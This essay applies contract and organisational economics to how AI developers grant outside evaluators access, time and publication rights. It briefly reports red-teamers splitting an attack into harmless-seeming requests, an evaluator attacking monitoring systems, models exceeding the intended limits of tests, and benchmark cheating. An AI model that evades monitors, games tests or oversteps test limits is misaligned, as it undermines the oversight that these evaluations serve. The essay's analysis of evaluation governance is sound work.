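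Even here, the contract left open what counted as a break. By Anthropic's account, the model in one case had only found and repaired a flaw, which company policy allows. In the other 10, the testers had split the attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, which policy also allowed. Four of the 10 led to a working attack, but only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic's reading may well be right, but a stricter client could have counted those four as failures, since an attacker could also use two models.

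Capability tests are also harder to specify than a list of questions, because a model's score depends on its token budget (how much text it can read and write) and its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. When the UK institute raised the limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI now advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This advice helps guard against weak tests, but it also gives OpenAI a role in shaping the outside evaluator's method.

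Developers therefore contract out some work because it is easy to specify, mainly the attacks and the ready-made benchmarks. This can't explain why they contract out METR's open-ended research tests or Apollo's search for scheming, where the client doesn't know in advance what the evaluator should look for.

### What drug companies contract out

Drug companies face a similar choice with clinical trials, and there is much better data on how they make it. Pierre Azoulay, in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (2004), studied 6,826 trials that 53 companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999. The companies ran some trials with their own staff and hired contract research organisations, which manage trials for a fee, to coordinate others. Contractors worked on 7.7% of the trials in 1995 and 22.9% in 1999.

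Azoulay studied clinical monitors, who supervise the doctors taking part in a trial. Monitors produce data by checking that every form matches the patient's records. They also produce knowledge, such as an explanation for something unexpected. In one trial of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, few patients were enrolling. The monitors noticed that private clinics lagged behind university hospitals, and found that the clinics had to send lung biopsies to an outside laboratory and wait days for the results. The company replaced the biopsy with a special X-ray, and enrolment improved a great deal. A list of the monitors' duties written at the start of the trial would not have included finding this problem.

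Drug companies tended to contract out the trials that mostly needed data and keep the ones that mostly needed knowledge. Azoulay could not observe directly which kind a trial was, so he used the share of its sites at academic medical centres as a proxy for knowledge, reasoning that companies choose academics when they want new ideas. The average share was 65% in trials that companies kept and 45% in trials they contracted out. With other factors held constant, raising the share from 61% to 100% lowered the chance of contracting out from 17.3% to 14%. The pattern held among trials by the same company, and even among trials of the same drug.

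Azoulay's explanation comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 theory. When a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the other. Suppose a monitor can spend a day checking 50 forms or finding out why patients aren't enrolling. A bonus for each form encourages the monitor to check forms, even if the other work is worth far more to the drug company.

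Contractors based bonuses and promotions heavily on counts such as forms checked and errors resolved, and each employee worked on several clients' trials at once. Drug companies assigned their own monitors to one trial or one drug and relied on managers' overall impressions of their work. In Azoulay's interviews, at six drug and biotechnology companies and seven contractors, former contractor employees called their former employers "data sweatshops". A client with a routine trial may want exactly this kind of high-volume, closely measured work.

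The drug companies could not fix this with a better contract, because they could not control which people the contractor assigned. Some had been promised an experienced team and got beginners. If a good monitor left the project, neither the client nor a court could tell whether the person had resigned or the contractor had moved them to another client. Azoulay therefore defined contracting out as giving the contractor the right to assign employees to projects. In Grossman and Hart's theory, residual rights come from owning an asset. Azoulay argued that the right to assign employees can play a similar role, even though it does not come from ownership, because a contract can specify who makes the assignments but not how they should make them as the project unfolds.

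One weakness in the evidence is that it treats the use of academics as a sign of knowledge work, when companies also hire academics to impress regulators and doctors. Azoulay expected the link to be weaker in trials where prestige was the likelier motive. He took the results as support, but the differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so this check is largely inconclusive. The data also left out trials in which the contractor negotiated with the doctors itself. These were probably more routine, and including them might have strengthened the pattern.

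### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison fits the work that AI developers keep. Anthropic's staff resemble the in-house monitors when they use a new model every day and notice that it states guesses as facts or keeps trying something that isn't working. Nobody could have specified those observations in a contract. The comparison also fits some of the work that developers contract out. 10a Labs, a red-teaming firm, reported 6,700 prompts for Fable 5.1, and a client can check that number much more easily than it can judge how inventive the prompts were.

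The comparison with drug trials fails most clearly on credibility. Drug companies did not give credibility as a reason for hiring contractors, and an official at the US Food and Drug Administration told Azoulay that regulators saw no conflict of interest in a company monitoring its own trial. The agency's examiners generally didn't know whether a company had used a contractor. Frontier AI has no equivalent regulator that approves each model based on trial data, so who does the testing matters much more. This is why AI developers contract out exploratory work that, on Azoulay's account, they should keep in-house.

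The incentives differ too. The problem with drug contractors came from strong rewards for countable work, but METR takes no money from developers and its researchers choose many of their own questions. Commercial red-teaming firms are more like the drug contractors Azoulay studied, though there is no comparable data on how these firms reward their staff.

AI developers have a strong reason to keep evaluation work in-house, because it depends on a model that belongs to one company and that its rivals would love to copy. Drug companies hardly had this reason to keep clinical trials in-house. The physical assets in a trial were ordinary things such as computers, and Azoulay found that neither asset ownership nor the theft of ideas figured much in the decision to contract out.

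Drug companies contract out far more work than they did in the 1990s. World Pharmaceuticals' *The shifting roles of CROs* cites a 2017 estimate by the contractor Parexel that about 64% of clinical development was outsourced. Parexel sells this service, and its estimate measures something different from Azoulay's, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The increase still suggests that the 2026 division of labour between AI developers and outside evaluators may be an early one.

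### Who should build which test?

The evaluation work that developers contract out may differ from what would serve the public. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose criteria for choosing who designs a test, as opposed to who runs it. The candidates are government institutes, governments working with hired experts, independent groups with outside funding, and the developers themselves.

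Some of the criteria concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgently the test is needed, and how important it is that the designer has good incentives. Others concern the method, including how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else could verify that the test works.

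The paper applies these criteria in two steps. The first is to identify who can build the test, which rules out anyone without the skill, money, clearance or access. The second is to determine which of the remaining candidates would be fastest and most efficient, and which are independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If a capable designer has a conflict of interest, the paper considers whether a public body would notice a test that didn't work, and how long that would take.

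Even within a single field, they assign different tests to different evaluators. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may need classified information and deep access to the model, so they assign it to government institutes. They would have governments fund several independent groups to study whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information, and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of criminal hacking that need only ordinary access to a model. The authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute, which could gain work from these recommendations.

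The two steps conflict in the work that developers keep. Only Anthropic can build a test like CoBench from its own records, so it is the most capable evaluator. But it also has an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders can verify very little about a test made of confidential messages and code. The same is true of a judgement based on months of staff experience. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest enabling more actors to do this work, either by letting outsiders develop tests on the company's servers or through research interfaces that give deeper access without handing over the model. They also suggest that a public body could negotiate access for evaluators, so that they would not have to ask the company they are testing.

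## Which rights do developers keep as the work becomes harder to specify?

Besides access to the model, an evaluator's contract can settle which version the evaluator tests, how long it has, what methods it uses, who does the work, who supervises them and who may end the engagement early. Each of these is a separate control right, and an evaluator can gain one while losing another.

Under its October 2026 terms, Anthropic seems to keep less control as the work gets harder to specify. METR, which has the broadest task and the deepest access, can publish without approval, while SecureBio, which is reviewing a single chapter of a report, needs approval. One might expect the opposite, because the developer owns the model and decides whatever the contract leaves open.

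### What the two sides bargain over

Evaluators can usually request a particular version of a model but can't require the developer to provide it. SecureBio asks for one snapshot as close as possible to what the public will use, with the same tools and safeguards, and another without safety filters or safety training. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge some risk, its policy is to say so in its public report.

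Depth of access is harder to pin down, because people use the word "access" for several different things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. They divide access to the model into three grades:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought.
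- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens all of the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model.

Access to a model without safeguards still counts as black-box, the lowest grade, if the evaluator can only send the model requests. By this measure, the access METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box, even though it included a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought.

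Information can cover training data, the developer's own test results, how it will deploy the model and details of its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine this information with access to the model. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release significantly more capable than the last. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result. They match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

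Deeper access can reveal information that a developer's rivals would like to have, and staff have to set it up and monitor it. For example, an evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities can work out its size and parts of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries could handle most of these problems. They add that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weak, because volunteering for black-box testing doesn't show that a company would gain from deeper access.

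Evaluators guard their control over method more closely. SecureBio chooses its own methods and limits what developers learn about its tests. It gives them summary scores but no solutions or results for individual tasks, so that they can't train a model to pass. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares the model's score on these with its score on the others. A much lower score on the private tasks would suggest that the model had seen the others before.

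Developers tend to set the qualifications for staff and let the evaluator pick the people. Anthropic wants evaluators who are competent and independent of the company, for example by owning no shares in it and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The choice of people can matter a great deal. METR sent one employee to attack Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, so the result depended heavily on that person's ingenuity. As Azoulay found with drug trials, a contract can specify who assigns the staff but not much about how good the assignment must be.

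Supervision covers the evaluator as well as the model. Charnock and colleagues list methods from other industries, such as accounts that switch off automatically, logs of every file an assessor opens, and rooms where visitors read documents under escort. AI developers have an extra reason to supervise, because evaluators often test models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners, and attributed this to the test settings and controls combined with the models' growing abilities.

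Either side may also want to refuse or end an evaluation. SecureBio reserves the right to decline one if it thinks a developer could misuse its tests. Developers can withdraw access to the model, and some agreements make this explicit. In METR's joint exercise with four companies in early 2026, each company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information.

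### From a benchmark to an embedded team

How these rights work depends on how much of the job the parties can describe beforehand. The table compares them for a fixed benchmark run, open-ended red-teaming and an embedded team, generalising from the engagements of 2025 and 2026.

| Right | Fixed benchmark run | Open-ended red-teaming | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer supplies it, sometimes at the evaluator's request | Developer chooses the model or system to attack | Developer sets an outer limit, and the evaluator may sample versions within it |
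| Depth of access | Usually requests and answers | May include details of safeguards or monitors | Internal records, systems and staff, with exclusions |
| Time | Days | Days to a few weeks | Weeks to months |
| Method | The test's designer fixes it | Evaluator improvises within agreed limits | Evaluator sets priorities and changes them as it learns |
| Staffing | Matters little once the test exists | Evaluator chooses, and individual skill matters | Small team that must satisfy the developer |
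| Supervision | Developer can log every request | Someone has to watch the attack as it happens | Developer controls the hardware and accounts |
| Ending early | Little is lost, as the run is short | Evaluator may lose a promising line of attack | Evaluator may lose months of accumulated knowledge |

If both sides of a benchmark contract know which 200 tasks the model will attempt, with which tools and how many tries, little is left for either to control. They can still disagree about how to count cheating, as METR's trouble with Sol showed, but they have complete records to refer to.

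Red-teaming gives the evaluator more freedom because nobody can list the attacks in advance, but the developer still decides what the evaluator may attack. METR's exercise at Anthropic covered only a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems, and the idea for it came from an Anthropic staff member.

OpenAI's embedded agreement with METR similarly gives the evaluator wide discretion within limits set by the developer. OpenAI restricted the work to one training run, its largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour). This scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to try next. It can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did in training, and look at what OpenAI's monitors flagged.

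Much of the bargaining is over what auditors can access and examine. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope after Sam Altman had already promised them employee-like access. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI gives each evaluator only the resources its assessment needs, so the evaluator has to make a case for anything else. Anthropic instead gave METR access to what its own risk assessment teams can see, with listed exceptions such as customer data. Anthropic staff may share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages them to.

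How the contract defines access matters more than the number of desks or laptops. Suppose an embedded evaluator hears about a worrying experiment that nobody mentioned when the parties wrote the contract. If the contract lists what the evaluator may see, the evaluator needs the developer's permission to see the experiment. If it lists only what the evaluator may not see, the evaluator may see the experiment unless an exception covers it. Anthropic takes the second approach, which gives METR part of the residual control right over information, though Anthropic still runs the systems and could cut off METR's access.

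### Four days instead of five

Time is the easiest of these rights to write down, but an evaluator may still get less of it than agreed. NPR found that SecureBio got only four of its five agreed business days with GPT-6 Astra, based on a disclosure SecureBio had published under the AEF-1 standard. The standard says that 20 business days are often the minimum.

"Five business days" is a complete term, since anyone can count the days. But even if the agreement was legally binding, a nonprofit would be unlikely to sue over one day, and a court would rule long after the model was public. OpenAI controlled the access and the release date. SecureBio's actual remedy was to tell the public about the shortfall.

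Other evaluators work under similar pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, explained to NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

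Developers have reasons to keep evaluations short. Each extra week takes up staff time and may delay a release, which could let a rival release first. One solution is to separate evaluations from release dates. METR designed its joint exercise with the four companies to examine each company rather than one model, over a window from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and to repeat periodically. Embedded teams can also work independently of release dates, which removes the deadline without requiring developers to postpone a product.

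### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing a system that ties an evaluator's access to its freedom to publish. Reuters reported these terms on 15 October 2026:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
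| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio's task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Anthropic was also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and talking to Hugging Face, but Reuters did not report a tier for either.

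Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Like those inspectors, METR has office space and daily contact with staff. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its inspectors.

The tiers also don't exactly match the levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. METR receives close to the information that their AL3 calls for, but the ban on architecture details may keep it from having full white-box access to the model. Their levels also don't cover publication, which is one of the main differences between SecureBio's terms and METR's.

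### Who should own a discovery?

The theory of incomplete contracts predicts that control matters more as the work becomes harder to specify. Who should hold it depends on whose effort the work needs most, so the theory does not predict that the developer will keep more control.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole worked this out for research in *The Management of Innovation* (1994). In their model, a research unit looks for an innovation that a customer will use. They can't describe the innovation in advance, so their contract can only specify who will own it. A customer who owns the innovation can use it without paying the research unit anything further, but has to bargain for it if the research unit is the owner.

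Suppose a discovery would be worth 100 to a drug company. A small research firm has a 70% chance of making it by working hard, which costs the firm 10, and a 40% chance otherwise. If the research firm will own the discovery, it expects to split the 100 equally with the drug company. Working hard then brings the research firm 25 on average (70% of 50, minus 10), compared with 20 if it doesn't, so it works hard. The drug company expects 35, for a combined 60.

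If the drug company owns the discovery, the research firm gains nothing from success, so it makes less effort. The drug company then expects 40 and the research firm expects nothing. Their combined payoff is 20 lower than if the research firm owned the discovery, but the drug company's own payoff is 5 higher, so it prefers to be the owner.

The research firm could solve this by paying the drug company a little over 5 for ownership, and it would still be much better off. But it has to pay now, because the two can't write a contract about shares in a discovery they can't yet describe. If the firm has no cash, the drug company keeps ownership and 20 in joint value is lost. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a customer with more bargaining power may own an innovation that the researcher ought to own, simply because the researcher lacks cash.

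The customer should instead own the discovery if its money and expertise contribute most to it, even though the researcher will then try less hard.

An evaluator's finding is a discovery in this sense, and owning it largely means having the right to publish it. When the evaluator runs a ready-made benchmark, its initiative adds little, so the developer can control the result without discouraging much useful effort. But if six people have broad access to a company and must work out what to look for, what they find depends almost entirely on their initiative. If METR's staff expected Anthropic to suppress whatever they found, they would have less reason to look hard. On this reading, the theory predicts terms roughly like METR's.

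### What biotechnology contracts show

Josh Lerner and Robert Merges tested Aghion and Tirole's theory on real contracts in *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998). Small biotechnology firms often develop drugs with money from a larger partner, and the contracts divide rights much like those in AI evaluation: who manages the clinical trials, who controls the patents, and who can end the project. Lerner and Merges read 200 of these contracts and counted how many of 25 important rights went to the funding partner.

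They found that the smaller firm kept more control when it had more money of its own, as the theory predicts. They also studied a few alliances closely. In one, ALZA, a drug delivery company in severe financial difficulty, sold a controlling stake to the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in 1977.

Early-stage projects depend more on the researchers, so the theory predicts that researchers will keep more control over them, but the contracts gave only ambiguous support for this. That casts some doubt on the explanation of METR's terms above, which relies on the same reasoning. The evidence that money brings control is stronger than the evidence that control goes to whoever needs it most.

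Another study, by Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai (2003), suggests that the division of control affects results. They examined 200 agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995. When it was hard to raise money on the stock market, the firms were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner. Those alliances were significantly less successful than others, and the parties were especially likely to renegotiate them if markets recovered. Firms might have signed away weaker projects in bad years, which could also explain the worse results, but the renegotiations suggest that the parties thought the original split was poor.

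The two evaluators that Anthropic has placed fit this pattern. METR, which relies on donations, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026, while SecureBio sometimes needs clients to cover its costs. An evaluator with its own money can more easily turn down bad terms, although it doesn't buy publication rights with cash as a biotechnology firm might. Two cases are weak evidence, however, and the organisations differ in other ways, including how long they have worked with Anthropic on its risk reports.

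### Trust in place of clauses

A contract can't specify everything an evaluator should look for, or everything it should keep confidential because it would help a competitor. A developer that wants open-ended work therefore has to choose people whose judgement it trusts, and it can learn whom to trust by starting with smaller jobs.

Anthropic had many chances to learn about METR. By early October 2026, METR had reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with an unredacted copy of the 2025 pilot. It had also attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems and tested several Anthropic models before release. Any leak would probably have ended the relationship.

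METR has also tried to make itself easy to trust. It applies its levels of secrecy to funding and policy work as well as to what developers share, mainly to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems (METR, 2026). But in August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen a key for using public models and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic still gave METR employee-level access six weeks later.

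SecureBio's terms also fit this account. Anthropic began with a pilot review, moved on to a chapter of the next report, and has said that more access and freedom may follow. A developer that was only matching rights to tasks would have no reason to mention that possibility.

Other explanations are possible. Details about biological weapons can be dangerous to publish, so Anthropic may want to approve SecureBio's reports for reasons unrelated to trust. However, SecureBio already withholds hazardous material under its own rules. Outside pressure probably mattered too. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

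Anthropic also kept more control than the contrast between METR and SecureBio suggests. It still chooses who reaches the third tier, keeps three kinds of information off limits and can require redactions. Even narrow redactions can remove a lot when an evaluator's best evidence is commercially sensitive. In November 2026 METR published a study, separate from the embedded arrangement, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR see scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers, and METR was free to reach its own conclusions. But Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

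So METR's terms don't contradict the theory. Anthropic gave up one specific right, the veto over publication, and part of its control over what METR may see. It kept the broader power to decide who gets access, and trust in METR made the concessions less risky.

### The right to walk away

The right to end a contract becomes more valuable when the contract can't specify the work. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (2010), Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier start with a drug company that pays a biotechnology firm for research and worries that the firm will spend the money on its own projects. The drug company may see this happening but be unable to prove it in court.

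Their solution is to let the drug company end the agreement at any time and take broad rights to the research, but to make ending it costly. Suppose that halfway through, continuing is worth 60 to the drug company if the researchers have stuck to the project and 10 if they have drifted away from it. Ending the agreement gives the company patents worth 70 in the first case, because it no longer has to share the gains, and 40 in the second. If ending were free, the company would always do it, even when the researchers had done nothing wrong.

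Now suppose that ending the agreement costs the company 20. In the good case, stopping would leave it with 50, less than the 60 from continuing, so it continues. In the bad case, stopping would leave it with 20, more than the 10 from continuing, so it stops. Because the researchers know this, they have a reason to stay on the project.

Lerner and Malmendier tested the idea on 584 biotechnology research agreements. They treated research as hard to specify if, at signing, the parties could not name a lead product candidate, the compound they hoped to turn into a drug. In those cases, contracts more often combined a right to terminate with broad rights to the research, as the model predicts.

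A developer that brings in evaluators likewise can't easily prove that an embedded team is using its access for other research, so it will want to be able to end the arrangement. Unlike the drug company, it already owns the main asset and may pay nothing to leave. In METR's joint exercise, the four named companies stayed to the end, but companies could leave silently, so readers of METR's report can't tell whether any others joined and dropped out.

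A silent exit is the free termination that Lerner and Malmendier warn against in their model. A developer could use it to stop an evaluator that was wasting its access, but also one that was about to find something embarrassing. Charging for termination would do little to deter a company as rich as OpenAI or Google. The evaluator could instead reserve the right to announce that a developer had withdrawn, and at what stage. A developer with a good reason for leaving could then explain it, while one avoiding bad news would have to weigh the finding against the suspicion its withdrawal would raise.

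## When does an evaluator's judgement decide what the developer does?

Developers keep the right to decide whether to release an AI model, but that right is of little use to a developer that can't tell which choice is better. A developer with no biologists on staff could hold every right over a release and still do whatever its biosecurity evaluator recommends. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's top executives, for example, have formal authority over its divisions but often approve whatever the divisions propose.

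The developer has formal authority mostly because it owns the AI model, which gives it the residual control rights. Real authority depends on what each party knows, so an evaluator can gain or lose it without any change to the contract.

### How an agent without the right to decide can decide

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a principal and an agent choose one project from several, or none. For a developer and an evaluator, the projects might be ways of handling an AI model that is nearly ready: release it to everyone, release it with stricter safeguards, offer it only to vetted users, or train it further. At the start, neither side knows how much it would gain or lose from each option. At least one option is so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing at random.

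Both sides then investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what all the options are worth, and the agent has probability e. A higher probability takes more effort, which reduces the principal's payoff by g_P(E) and the agent's by g_A(e). Each further increase in probability reduces the payoff by more than the last.

The principal gains B from its own favourite option and can expect a share α of B from the agent's favourite. The agent gains b from its own favourite and can expect a share β of b from the principal's. When α is 1, the principal expects to gain as much from the agent's favourite as from its own.

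Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. If it is informed, it picks its favourite. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts the agent's proposal, because αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The payoffs are:

- Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The agent has real authority in the second case, which occurs with probability (1 − E)e.

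Each side investigates until a slightly better chance of finding out costs as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of that last bit of effort, the first-order conditions are:

- Principal: (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)
- Agent: (1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The principal gains less from investigating when the agent is likely to find something the principal would like. The agent's work matters only when the principal is uninformed, so the agent puts in less effort when the principal investigates more.

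If the principal delegates, an informed agent picks its own favourite and nobody can overrule it. An uninformed agent follows the principal's suggestion, if there is one. The payoffs become:

- Principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)
- Agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

The first-order conditions become:

- Principal: (1 − e)B = g_P′(E)
- Agent: (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e)

After delegation, the agent searches harder because the principal can no longer discard its work, while the principal searches less. Delegation therefore increases the agent's initiative but reduces the principal's control.

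### When delegating pays

Let both benefits equal 1, and let effort cost the principal E² and the agent e², so that their marginal costs are 2E and 2e. If α and β are both 0.5 and the principal keeps authority, the conditions are 1 − 0.5e = 2E and 1 − E = 2e, which give E = 3/7 and e = 2/7. The principal then gets 0.429 from its own choices and 0.082 from accepting the agent's proposals, and its effort costs 0.184, so its payoff is 0.327.

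| α and β | Who has formal authority | E | e | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Principal | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.327 |
| 0.5 | Agent | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.296 |
| 0.9 | Principal | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.416 |
| 0.9 | Agent | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.423 |

When α and β, which measure how far the two sides agree, are both 0.5, the principal does better by keeping authority. Delegating would gain it 0.102 through reduced effort but lose it 0.133 through choices it likes less. When both are 0.9, delegating is better because the principal gains 0.022 through reduced effort and loses only 0.015 through worse choices. The two arrangements are equally good when α and β are about 0.70.

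The agent doesn't always want the right to decide, either. Because the example is symmetrical, at 0.9 the agent gets 0.423 if the principal keeps authority and 0.416 if the agent has it. At that value, each side would rather leave the decision, and most of the work, to the other.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) describes a laboratory game based on the theory, in which players often kept authority even when giving it up would have earned them more. Players in control also put in more effort than was worthwhile, while many subordinates put in too little. A developer may therefore refuse to delegate a decision simply because it likes being in charge.

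### Overload and deadlines

An overloaded principal can also lose real authority while keeping formal authority. If overload doubles the cost of the principal's investigation to 2E², with α and β at 0.5, E falls from 0.43 to 0.20 and e rises from 0.29 to 0.40. The chance that the agent's proposal decides the matter rises from 0.16 to 0.32, and the principal's payoff falls from 0.327 to 0.28.

With α and β at 0.9, the same overload raises the principal's payoff from 0.416 to 0.428. The agent works harder because it expects its proposals to be accepted, and the principal likes most of them. A principal might want to promise not to interfere, but the promise isn't credible if the principal has time to spare. Aghion and Tirole remark that the principal could not commit itself to playing golf instead, whereas a manager with too many subordinates can't check them all.

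Deadlines have a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking uses up a large part of its useful life, so the principal checks briefly and then approves the proposal. Outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they first get involved when it arrives.

AI developers are short of time, but this doesn't necessarily give their evaluators more influence. An urgent release also leaves the evaluator less time to learn anything, as when SecureBio got four days with GPT-6 Astra. The developer's leadership then gets its proposal from the staff who built the model and want to release it, so those staff, rather than the evaluator, gain the real authority that the leadership loses.

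### A developer that lacks the evaluator's knowledge

The theory implies that an evaluator's advice carries most weight where the developer can't easily find out for itself. For example, SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol could design genetic sequences that beat a commercial screening program, and few AI researchers could have built that test. On automated AI research, the developer's own staff use the AI model every day, so the developer is likely to be well informed already (E is high) and an outside opinion rarely decides what it does. Aghion and Tirole similarly expect principals to keep control of decisions in the areas they know best from experience.

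What each side stands to lose also matters. The principal loses B(1 − α) when it has to accept the agent's choice instead of its own, and the agent loses b(1 − β) when it has to accept the principal's. Leaving effort aside, a principal that needs the agent's cooperation should give up the decisions where its own loss is small compared with the agent's. A developer could lose a great deal from a postponed release, whereas the choice of test method matters more to the evaluator. The actual division of decisions roughly follows this pattern, with the developer deciding on release and the evaluator choosing the method.

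The theory also fits poorly because it assumes that nothing happens if neither side learns anything, whereas developers usually release an AI model unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. An evaluator that finds nothing or runs out of time therefore doesn't change the decision, and it gains real authority only by producing a strong objection.

Evaluators also serve the public, whose gains and losses appear in neither the developer's payoff nor the evaluator's. In the example, a developer should trust an evaluator more when α is higher, meaning that their preferences are closer. But an evaluator that wants what the developer wants is the least useful to the public, which most needs one that would object when the developer would rather go ahead. The theory explains when a developer will follow an evaluator's judgement, but not whether the resulting decision is good for people outside the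 contract.

The developer can also ignore or replace its evaluator. In the theory, an uninformed principal that rejects the agent's proposal gets nothing. But a developer that dislikes one evaluator's advice can rely on its own staff or hire another firm, and it can still release the model. Some proposals would give an outside body the power to stop a release, which would change who holds formal authority.

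An evaluator that expects the developer to overrule it may also have reason to withhold information. Suppose it knows something that would make the developer's investigation easier, such as where to look for a flaw. The evaluator gets βb if the developer becomes informed, and expects eb from its own work if the developer stays uninformed, so it shares what it knows only if β is greater than e. In the example, α and β are 0.2 and e is 0.26, so the evaluator doesn't share. An evaluator with formal authority would, because an informed developer could only help.

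### Delegating or listening to advice

Aghion and Tirole's theory is largely about effort. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asked whether a principal should delegate a decision to an agent who already knows more, or keep the decision and listen to the agent's advice. He found that delegating is better as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

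Suppose a developer has to set the strictness of its safeguards on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer's ideal setting depends on facts that only the evaluator knows, and is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The evaluator always wants a setting 0.1 higher than that ideal. The developer's loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and its ideal.

If the developer delegates, the safeguards are always 0.1 stricter than it wants, a loss of 0.01. If it asks for advice instead, the evaluator has a reason to exaggerate, so the developer has a reason to discount any figure it hears. The evaluator can credibly report only whether the developer's ideal is above or below 0.3. The developer then sets the safeguards at the middle of the reported range, 0.65 or 0.15, and loses about 0.031 on average. That is about three times the loss from delegating, but less than the 0.083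 it would lose on average by ignoring the evaluator and setting the safeguards at 0.5.

If the evaluator wants a setting 0.3 higher than the developer does, it can't credibly report anything. Delegating would then give the developer a loss of 0.09, so the developer does slightly better by choosing 0.5 on its own.

A developer could let the evaluator choose but keep a veto. Dessein found that a veto typically makes the principal, here the developer, worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An evaluator who fears a veto has reason to propose whatever the developer will accept, so the proposal reveals less of what the evaluator knows. Dessein also identified cases in which the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary. For a developer, this might be an internal safety committee whose preferences lie between those of the product team and the evaluator.

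These results apply to decisions with many possible settings, but a release is often a yes-or-no decision. *Accept or Reject* shows that when an uninformed principal can only accept or reject, advice leads to the same outcome as delegation, provided the advice is informative at all.

An evaluator with no right to decide on a release can still decide it in practice if the developer sees only its advice and not its estimate of the danger. Suppose a release earns the developer 10 if the AI model is safe and costs it 30 if the model is dangerous. The developer would want to release whenever the chance of danger is below 25%, but the evaluator advises against release whenever the chance is above 20%. If the chance averages 40% in the cases where the evaluator objects, releasing against its advice would lose 6 on average, so the developer follows every objection. It does so even when the chance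 is 22%, though it would have released if it had known the figure.

The argument fails once the developer has its own evidence, because the developer can then overrule only the objections it disagrees with. An evaluator that explains its findings in detail, as good practice requires, makes this easier.

### Advice before a release
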